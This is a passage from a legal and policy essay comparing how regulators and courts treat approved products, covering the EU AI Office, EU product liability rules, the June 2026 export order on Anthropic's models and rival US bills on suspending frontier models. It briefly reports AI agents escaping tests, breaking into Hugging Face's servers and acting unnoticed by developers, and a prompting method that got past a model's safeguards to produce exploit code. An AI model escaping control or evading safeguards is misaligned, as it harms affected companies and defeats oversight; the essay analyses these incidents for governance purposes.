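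The lawsuits did reveal more about what Merck had known and how it had presented its research. In a 2008 article on trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease, Bruce Psaty and Richard Kronmal used documents from the litigation and found that Merck's internal analyses in April 2001 showed significantly more deaths among patients taking the drug, and that its report to the FDA made the difference look smaller. Merck disputed their account. Joseph Ross and colleagues, in "Pooled Analysis of Rofecoxib Placebo-Controlled Clinical Trial Data" (2009), combined Merck's trials and concluded that the heart risk was detectable by June 2001, more than three years before Merck withdrew the drug. Some of these researchers had worked as paid experts for plaintiffs, so they had a reason to interpret the evidence against Merck.

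The FDA already knew some of what the litigation revealed. In 2005 the editors of the *New England Journal of Medicine* learned through the litigation that the published VIGOR paper had left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. The FDA had known about all three before its advisers met in February 2001, but it was slow to act on data that doctors lacked.

The Vioxx juries were no more consistent than the Roundup ones. The first jury awarded a Texas widow $253 million, but an appeals court later threw out the whole award. Merck won most of the trials that followed and settled most of the remaining claims for $4.85 billion in 2007. The litigation exposed how Merck had handled evidence of the drug's danger but did not uncover the danger itself, so Vioxx supports a narrower claim than people usually make for it.

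### What approval should be worth

A legislature that creates a regulator has to decide how much the regulator's approval should count in a later lawsuit. It can make approval a complete defence, treat it as evidence of care that a jury may weigh against other evidence, or give it no weight.

A 1995 Michigan statute gave drug companies a complete defence against patients' lawsuits over a drug if the FDA had approved it and the company had sold it with the approved label. The statute made an exception for companies that had deceived the FDA, but a federal appeals court held that the exception applied only if the FDA itself had found the deception. Michigan's Vioxx patients therefore had little chance in court, while patients in other states shared in the settlement. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

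If approval is a complete defence, companies have a reason to submit to a demanding review. They also have more reason to capture the agency, because a company that wins it over no longer has to worry about juries. Justice Clarence Thomas joined the majority in *Durnell* but observed in a separate opinion that large established companies often have considerable influence over agency rules.

In most states, juries can treat an agency's approval of a product as evidence that the company took care, but may still find the company careless. Texas gives approval more weight for medicines. Since 2003, its courts have had to presume that an FDA-approved warning was adequate unless the patient proves one of a few exceptions, such as that the company withheld important information. Letting juries decide how much weight to give approval keeps a check on the agency, but allows inconsistent verdicts like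 those in the Roundup trials.

Giving approval no weight makes sense when the agency never examined the matter in dispute. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), Texas peanut farmers said a pesticide had damaged their crops. The EPA had approved the label without checking whether the product worked as the label claimed, and the Supreme Court held that federal law did not automatically block the farmers' suits.

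A law on frontier AI could combine these approaches. Suppose an agency tests a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon and approves the safeguards against that use. A thief later steals the model because of the developer's poor computer security, which the agency never checked. The approval could be a strong defence to a claim about the safeguards, but it should not count in a claim about the theft. It should also stop counting as a defence if the developer retrains the model in a way that makes the agency's tests out of date. A review every 15 years, as the pesticide statute requires, would be far too slow to catch such changes.

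It also matters whether the developer is free to improve its safeguards. Kavanaugh thought it unfair to penalise Monsanto for using a label it was not allowed to change. An AI developer that could tighten its safeguards without asking the agency would be in a position closer to Wyeth's, which could have strengthened its warning at any time.

Legislators could also borrow from *Albrecht* and protect only a developer that had given the agency all the relevant evidence. Boeing, which left the FAA with an outdated picture of MCAS, would not have qualified. But the two sides may then spend years arguing about what the agency knew. In the Fosamax litigation, an appeals court sided with the patients in 2024, 15 years after the FDA's refusal, because it was still unclear whether the agency had objected to the warning itself or only to Merck's wording.

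## The European AI Office as a specialist regulator

The European Union already has a specialist regulator for frontier models, the AI Office, which is a department of the European Commission. It supervises companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, using powers from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies and take their models off the European market. By early December it had sent several rounds of questions but had not announced a fine or a recall.

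### The developer decides first

The Act puts its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's advanced capabilities. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it, though the developer can argue otherwise. Article 55 requires the developer to:

- test the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave;
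- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The Act does not define how much risk may remain. Companies can fill that gap by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while non-signatories have to convince the Commission in some other way.

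The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. It requires a safety protocol that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the developer defines tiers of risk, usually by what the model can do, and explains when it would consider the risk acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks, and may keep developing or selling the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Independent evaluators must normally also test the model, unless it resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

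The developer sends the AI Office its protocol and, normally by the time of release, a report explaining its decision. The developer does not need the Office's approval of either document before release, so the Office is a weaker gatekeeper than the FAA.

But the Office can judge whether safety measures are adequate, which California's SB 53 does not cover. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model can break into a well-defended network in one of 20 attempts, and the developer calls this acceptable because it monitors its users. California could penalise the developer if it did not monitor them as promised. The AI Office could also argue that the monitoring was too weak, because the AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk itself. That argument would be harder to win against a company that had followed the Code closely.

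### Powers since August 2026

The Commission now has four main powers over these developers:

- It can demand documents and answers.
- It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
- It can order a developer to obey the Act or reduce a serious risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
- It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

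For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the largest possible fine is 3% of turnover, which is €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can impose a fine only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so an agency will decide a question of negligence that an American court would often leave to a jury.

The power to test models could go well beyond the terms that METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and every kind of access that the developer's employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging so that it cannot see which tests they are running.

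In urgent cases, the same regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about evaluators with ties to developers, although it does not expressly mention old shareholdings.

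A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons. The Commission may then investigate but does not have to, though an alert would make it harder for officials to claim later that they had not been warned.

### Models that are still being tested

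Lawyers disagree about whether these powers would cover an incident like the one at Hugging Face. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Yet Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties begin with the first large training run and last until they retire the model (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026).

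Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus. He described the Act as product legislation that focuses on when a company puts something on the market. Four members of the European Parliament take the narrower view and argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

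The Commission's reading better suits a law meant to prevent a loss of control, which can happen before release. But the exemption is in the Act, and a company facing a large fine would certainly rely on it. An agent's break-in to a real company's servers could arguably count as testing in real-world conditions, even though the developer never intended it. Only the EU's courts can settle how the exemption applies.

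### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on August 24 according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or August 29 according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. According to Mondaq, the Office used one set to ask developers how they secured their models, used outside evaluators and monitored models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, had found the Office "very cooperative" before the requests.

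On September 11, Regnier said it was high time for developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what companies tell it. It had already struggled to get hold of Anthropic's Mythos, and The New Indian Express reports that American export controls delayed its tests of the model for months.

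The duty to report incidents has worked only in part. Soares writes that the Commission acknowledged that, in one case, OpenAI had not filed a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the Commission sent both companies further questions on November 6. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

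Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A reporting duty cannot reveal something the developer has failed to notice. The FAA also depended on Boeing for information, but Boeing's engineers at least knew about the 10-second simulator result.

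Outsiders have limited ways to report violations to the AI Office. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel for people who work with AI companies, and another for businesses that build products on a developer's model. The public complaints tool does not cover the duties on general-purpose models. If a model attacks a company, that company therefore has no formal channel to complain about those duties unless it also builds on the model.

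Four months is too short to call the Office timid. Its questions may be the start of an investigation, and a hasty recall could easily fail in court. But the Office has not yet publicly told any developer that the developer's safeguards are inadequate, so other developers still have no decision showing what it will accept.

### Staff and pay

Virkkunen replied to a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Most of that unit had technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The New Indian Express gives a total of about 125 staff. Many of them do not supervise developers, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the safety and compliance units, the two that do.

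The Commission hopes to add about 40 people to those units in 2027 if the budget allows. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises jobs for specialists in testing models, protecting their weights, and the main areas of risk, and for lawyers and administrators. The contracts last one year, with extensions up to six years, and applicants must be EU citizens.

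The AI Office's job advertisements in 2025 offered $55,000 to $120,000 a year with low taxes, while technical staff at the leading developers could easily earn more than $1 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following September. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, now holds it.

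Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no power to regulate them, had about 250 staff in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality and pays above usual civil service rates. Europe's staffing difficulty is therefore partly a result of its own choices. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

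Even the AI Office's present staff know far more about AI than a typical judge or jury. They compare less well with the developers, whose engineers outnumber them and work with the newest models every day. The six-year limit on contract posts makes this worse, because experienced staff will have to leave. Many of the best-paid jobs open to them will be at the companies they supervised, though the posts do carry rules on conflicts of interest.

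### Who wrote the Code

Regulatory capture matters more for the Code than for most technical guidance, because the Code fills in what the Act left open. Independent experts led the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and campaign groups could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

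The participants in drafting the Code did not all have the same access. Developers had their own workshops with the experts in charge, and two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that this gave large technology companies an advantage. The Office had a reasonable justification, since developers know what is technically possible and would have to follow the Code, but an agency captured by the industry could give the same justification.

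One change between drafts gives some support to the complaint. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks every developer of these models had to assess. The third moved it to a list of risks to consider, and several legislators who had negotiated the Act protested. Under the final Code, developers are to consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination is not one of the four they must always assess. The first draft also treated the automation of AI research as a risk in itself, while the final Code lists it as one of several capabilities that might contribute to a risk.

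The Code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, despite objections from companies. Transformer reports that 27 companies had signed by mid-September 2025, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

This is weak evidence of capture under Carpenter and Moss's test. Companies wanted a lighter Code and had a good chance to argue for one. But the list of risks may have been shortened out of a sincere wish to focus on catastrophes, and nobody has shown that developers caused the change. So many companies may have signed because the Code's requirements were light, or because they preferred a known standard to arguing with the Commission.

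Governments may be a greater threat to the Office's independence than companies. The Office belongs to the Commission, which formally takes the decisions and also negotiates with the United States on trade. Most of the leading developers are American, and European investigations of American technology companies have already angered the US government. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, has asked for the Office to have operational independence. An independent agency could more easily recall an American model during a trade dispute, but it would answer less directly to elected politicians.

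### How the EU's courts can overrule the Commission

The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings before it imposes a fine, and must allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it under *Article 101* of the Act. The case starts in its lower court, the General Court, and no jury takes part.

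This power over the amount of a fine goes further than American arbitrary-and-capricious review. The judges are more cautious about overturning the technical findings behind a decision. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), they declined to replace the institutions' assessment of a complex risk with their own, and upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though the EU's scientific committee had seen no immediate danger. In *Commission v. Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court added that judges must still check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion.

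A developer fighting a recall would therefore do better to show that the Commission had ignored important test results than to ask judges to run a new assessment. It would usually have to obey the recall in the meantime, unless the court suspended it. The final ruling might come long after the model was obsolete. For example, the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market position, but the General Court did not cancel the fine until 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment only in 2024.

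### Product liability from December 2026

National courts will also judge AI products in suits brought by injured people. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states must apply the new rules to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The directive imposes strict liability and expressly treats software as a product. This largely settles whether software is a product, a question American judges have had to consider in the chatbot cases.

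The victim normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
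- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.
- Technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, but the victim shows that one is likely.

All four presumptions are rebuttable, so the court must accept the conclusion unless the company disproves it. Suppose an AI agent that controls a family's heating starts a fire. The developer hands over thousands of pages of test records, and no expert can trace the fault in the model. The family would probably lose if it had to prove exactly what went wrong. Under the last presumption, the family could win by showing that a defect was likely, unless the developer proved that there was none.

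The second presumption could let a victim use the AI Office's findings in court. If the Office found that a developer had broken Article 55, the victim could argue that the model was therefore defective. The developer would reply that a duty to manage systemic risks is not the kind of product safety rule the directive covers. Obeying the Act would not protect a developer the way the EPA's approval protected Monsanto in *Durnell*. It would be a defence only if the legal requirement itself had caused the defect.

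The directive would help few victims of an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property and data. That excludes Hugging Face, whose servers are business property. A developer can also avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market. Gori told Soares that this raises the question of whether a developer can simply say it did not want a model to get out, or whether someone should examine what it did to prevent that. Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may exclude it.

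A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped both businesses and individuals sue companies for fault under national law. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault had caused the harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. This leaves a European company attacked by an escaped model to rely on the negligence law of one of 27 countries, with no common rule to make its case easier to prove. The four members of Parliament who criticised the exemption for testing also count the withdrawal among the gaps in EU law.

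## The 2026 order against Anthropic's models and the bills on who may stop a model

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's AI Office, but in June 2026 its government forced two of Anthropic's frontier models off the market. The Commerce Department placed them under export controls, the rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer the same day, and the controls lasted 18 days.

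Congress now has to decide who should be able to stop a model. A bill before the House would let the Commerce Secretary order a suspension, which a court would review later. A draft that Anthropic has been showing to legislators would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend computer systems.

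Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains the two powers he cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

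Lutnick stretched both powers. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and a bill to give it power over remote access was still pending in Congress. The military-intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, but the letter covered all foreigners, including those working for Anthropic in the United States. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

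The letter did not mention American users, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality. Anthropic therefore withdrew both models from everyone, which gave an export order the effect of a recall. LawAI, a think tank that studies law and AI, called the result a "de facto licensing regime".

### A concern that the government did not publish

The government published neither the letter nor its evidence. Most of what is known about the government's concern comes from Anthropic, which had the strongest reason to play it down. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specifics, and that officials had described a possible way around Fable's safeguards only verbally.

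Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable in a way that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

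Mayer Brown's summary of press reports is more alarming. It describes a method that unlocked Fable's unrestricted cyber capabilities, such as finding previously unknown vulnerabilities and writing working attack code. If that summary was right, Lutnick had good reason to act quickly, but if Anthropic was right, he had recalled a product for doing something its competitors' products also did. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the Amazon report. Amazon's interests don't help much in deciding, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and also sells its own models.

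Anthropic argued that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses, so applying the same standard to all of them would stop nearly all new releases. This is a fair objection, but Lutnick had to decide within three days of the release. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards kept Fable's users from using those abilities. An official who hears that someone has bypassed them cannot immediately know how much the method unlocks.

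Lutnick could have consulted experts in his own department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the department's own testers thought well of safeguards that Lutnick had considered too weak to leave in use. The public record does not show whether he consulted them before he signed the letter.

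### How the controls ended

On June 26 Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that the department did so because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

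Another developer could learn very little from this about how strong its own safeguards had to be. None of the three commitments sets a level of safety, and a 99 percent success rate against one technique is not a standard for others. In the same month, OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

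The courts played no visible part in ending the controls. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that it exceeded the department's legal authority. Courts usually dismiss such cases once the government withdraws the order, but Legion can argue that its case should continue because Lutnick has the right to reimpose the order.

### The Pentagon's separate ban

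Four months before the export order, the Department of War (the Pentagon) had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively barred government agencies and contractors from doing business with the company. According to EFF, a digital rights group, the declaration came after Anthropic resisted demands to use its models for killing people autonomously and spying on Americans. That earlier dispute was about the limits Anthropic put on its customers, while the June order was about people getting past a model's safeguards.

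Anthropic sued. Its claims included violations of free speech and due process, and that the designation was arbitrary and capricious, according to Tech Policy Press. In late March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the designation with a preliminary injunction. She described the administration's conduct as retaliation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. She did not need to decide whether any model was safe. A preliminary injunction applies only while a case continues, and Anthropic was still fighting the blacklisting in court in June, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein noted after the export order.

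Just Security reports speculation that the June order was a continuation of the earlier episode, but no public evidence proves it. Together, the two episodes show why a company might fear a hostile official as much as a regulator should fear a company's influence. The theories of capture that scholars have applied to the FAA mostly concern agencies that are too lenient, but a government that can stop a model on secret evidence can also treat a single company too harshly.

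### The FRONTIER Act: suspend first, review later

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

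The power over internal use would cover accidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face intrusion. The Secretary would still have to show that a repeat might cause a disaster of that size.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip both if the danger is too imminent. A final order needs written findings, and also a technical assessment if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings.

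The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules and license outside assessors. The Secretary must consult this official before acting but does not need the official's agreement. A political appointee could therefore overrule the department's own specialists, as FAA managers twice did over Boeing's designs. One reason for this arrangement is that someone has to weigh the danger against the harm of switching off a model that millions of people use, which is partly a political decision.

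A developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to decide. The Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. But the hearing takes place inside the department, and the Secretary chooses who runs it. The developer can go to court only after a final order, and only to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which would apply just arbitrary-and-capricious review.

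Had these rules applied in June, Anthropic would have seen the Amazon report and had a hearing. But the Secretary could still have suspended Fable for the 18 days that the June controls lasted without any judge reviewing the evidence, because a provisional order can last 45 days. The Secretary must publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but need not publish provisional orders. Congress must receive a copy of every order within three days.

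The bill's exception for constitutional claims covers only a claim that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. It may not cover a company that accepts the law but believes the Secretary used it to punish the company's opinions, which is close to what Anthropic argued in March. A judge might hear the case anyway, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must make its intent clear if it wants to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims. Congress could remove the doubt by adding retaliation claims to the exception.

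### Anthropic's draft: persuade a judge first

Anthropic had circulated its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published it on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the draft, which has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but a shorter list of dangers: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls.

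The main difference is that the Commerce Department could not suspend a model by itself. Even if it had concluded that disaster was imminent, it would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington for an order. The judge would have to decide whether the danger was real, rather than review someone else's decision afterwards.

The proposal resembles Anthropic's first letter on SB 1047, which accepted that the state could step in against an imminent catastrophe. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said the aim is for Commerce to be able to ask a court to block a model that has dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. An independent evaluator's assessment would support the request. thezvi quotes Cimino's reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

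Most safety advocates disliked the draft. Nathan Calvin, who had worked on SB 1047 for one of its sponsors, said it made him "viscerally angry" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Ketan Ramakrishnan called it "astonishingly bad". Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

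Hashim's claim follows from another provision of the draft, which creates a new power but bars every other federal department, agency and officer from suspending a model's development, sale or internal use. If a court held that this bar covers export controls, the government would lose the tool it used in June and get a slower one. How much it would lose depends on whether the June order was lawful, which no reported ruling has settled.

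The FRONTIER Act has a similar but narrower clause. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary could still send another letter like the one in June and say its purpose was to keep the model from foreign spies. The developer could then sue, arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason. Under either clause, stopping the government from acting on other grounds would require some argument over its motives.

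In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI as calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly on the government's emergency and rulemaking powers. Bullock added that someone who takes safety seriously might still weaken those two powers, because they are the easiest for a president who disliked a particular AI company to abuse.

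### One danger under both bills

Suppose an independent evaluator concludes on day 0 that a widely used model can shut down regional power grids, and that a short prompt gets past its safeguards. Both bills give the evaluator up to 72 hours to tell Commerce. This example assumes that the evaluator takes all 72 hours, the Secretary believes the report, and government lawyers need two more days to prepare a court case. The right-hand column also assumes that the ordinary federal rules on emergency court orders apply.

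| Day | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The Secretary issues a provisional order, which takes effect on delivery | Lawyers start preparing the case, and the model stays available |
| 5 | The model is off | Commerce files its request. The judge can suspend the model the same day, for up to 14 days |
| 13 | Last day for the developer to ask for a hearing | Both sides prepare evidence for the judge |
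| 19 | The department considers the developer's case | The temporary order ends unless the judge extends it or grants a longer one |
| 43 | Last day for the Secretary's decision, if the developer waited until day 13 to ask | A longer order may be in force, or the model may be back on sale |
| 48 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | |

A developer that asked for a hearing on day 3 would have a decision by day 33. The provisional order would then lapse within a week unless the Secretary made it final. A final order issued on day 43 would last until day 133, and the developer could sue immediately. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days of the suit, but the model would stay off during the suit unless the judge ordered otherwise. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison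 for up to ten years.

Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available for at least two more days. An attacker who already knows the prompt could use those days, but if the weakness takes months to exploit, there would be time for a hearing.

Invented figures help to compare the two designs. Say that suspending the model costs its users and developer $20 million a day, and that a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance each day of causing $10 billion in damage, an average of $100 million a day. Suspending a dangerous model then saves a net $80 million a day on average.

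- If the alarm is false, a 45-day suspension under the FRONTIER Act wastes $900 million. A judge who sees through it under Anthropic's draft saves all of that.
- If the alarm is real, the two-day delay under Anthropic's draft costs $160 million.

If the judge is never wrong, Anthropic's draft does better as long as fewer than about 85 percent of alarms are real. If the judge wrongly rejects one real alarm in ten, and the dangerous model then stays on sale for 45 days, each mistake costs $3.6 billion and the draft does better only if fewer than 64 percent of alarms are real. If the Secretary also corrects a false alarm after 18 days, as in June, that threshold falls to about 42 percent.

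In this example the judge's errors do more than twice as much harm as the delay, so Anthropic's design depends mainly on whether a judge can recognise a real danger within a few days. Kovera and McAuliff's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, even though the judges in it were under no such time pressure. The judge in Washington would at least hear from the developer, which would have a strong reason to point out flaws in the evaluator's tests. But like a regulator acting in advance, the judge might dismiss a danger because no disaster had happened yet.

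Both bills leave the first step to the Commerce Department. The Secretary "may" issue an order under the FRONTIER Act and may ask a judge for one under Anthropic's draft, but neither bill requires the Secretary to act on an evaluator's warning. A Secretary who was too close to the industry could ignore it. Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from a hostile government, but it does not help the public if the Secretary never seeks an order. Congress could address this by requiring the Secretary to publish reasons for rejecting a warning, or by letting a state or an evaluator go to the judge directly.

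### What would be left to the states

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would preempt state laws that put new substantive obligations on AI developers about disclosing catastrophic risks, outside auditing, or reporting incidents. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, and enforce general laws that do not single out AI developers.

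Negligence law and California's suit against OpenAI should survive, because both rest on general laws. Developers could try to argue otherwise from *Durnell*, in which the Supreme Court treated a jury's verdict as a state "requirement", a word that section 9 also uses. A developer accused of carelessly failing to hire an outside tester could claim that a verdict against it would in effect create a state auditing duty. The exception for general laws probably defeats this argument, but Congress could avoid years of litigation by stating that negligence suits may continue. Anthropic's draft preserves state liability law, according to Cimino.

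The draft would preempt state laws in roughly the same three areas. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority unless Congress passed a strong federal law, and critics did not think this draft was strong enough to justify limiting that authority. Cimino promised to rewrite the preemption clause so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down its own models.

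### Could a federal regulator be independent?

One way to protect developers from a vindictive official, and the public from a lenient one, is to give the power to an independent commission. Congress has traditionally given such commissions several members, who serve fixed terms and whom the president can dismiss only for limited reasons. The Supreme Court upheld these limits on dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

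President Trump challenged that precedent in March 2025 by dismissing Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without accusing her of any fault listed in the statute. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, his lawyers argued that the Constitution lets the president remove such officials at will. On that view, Congress could still create an AI commission with expert members from both parties, but its independence would depend on the president's restraint, because he could fire members for decisions he disliked.

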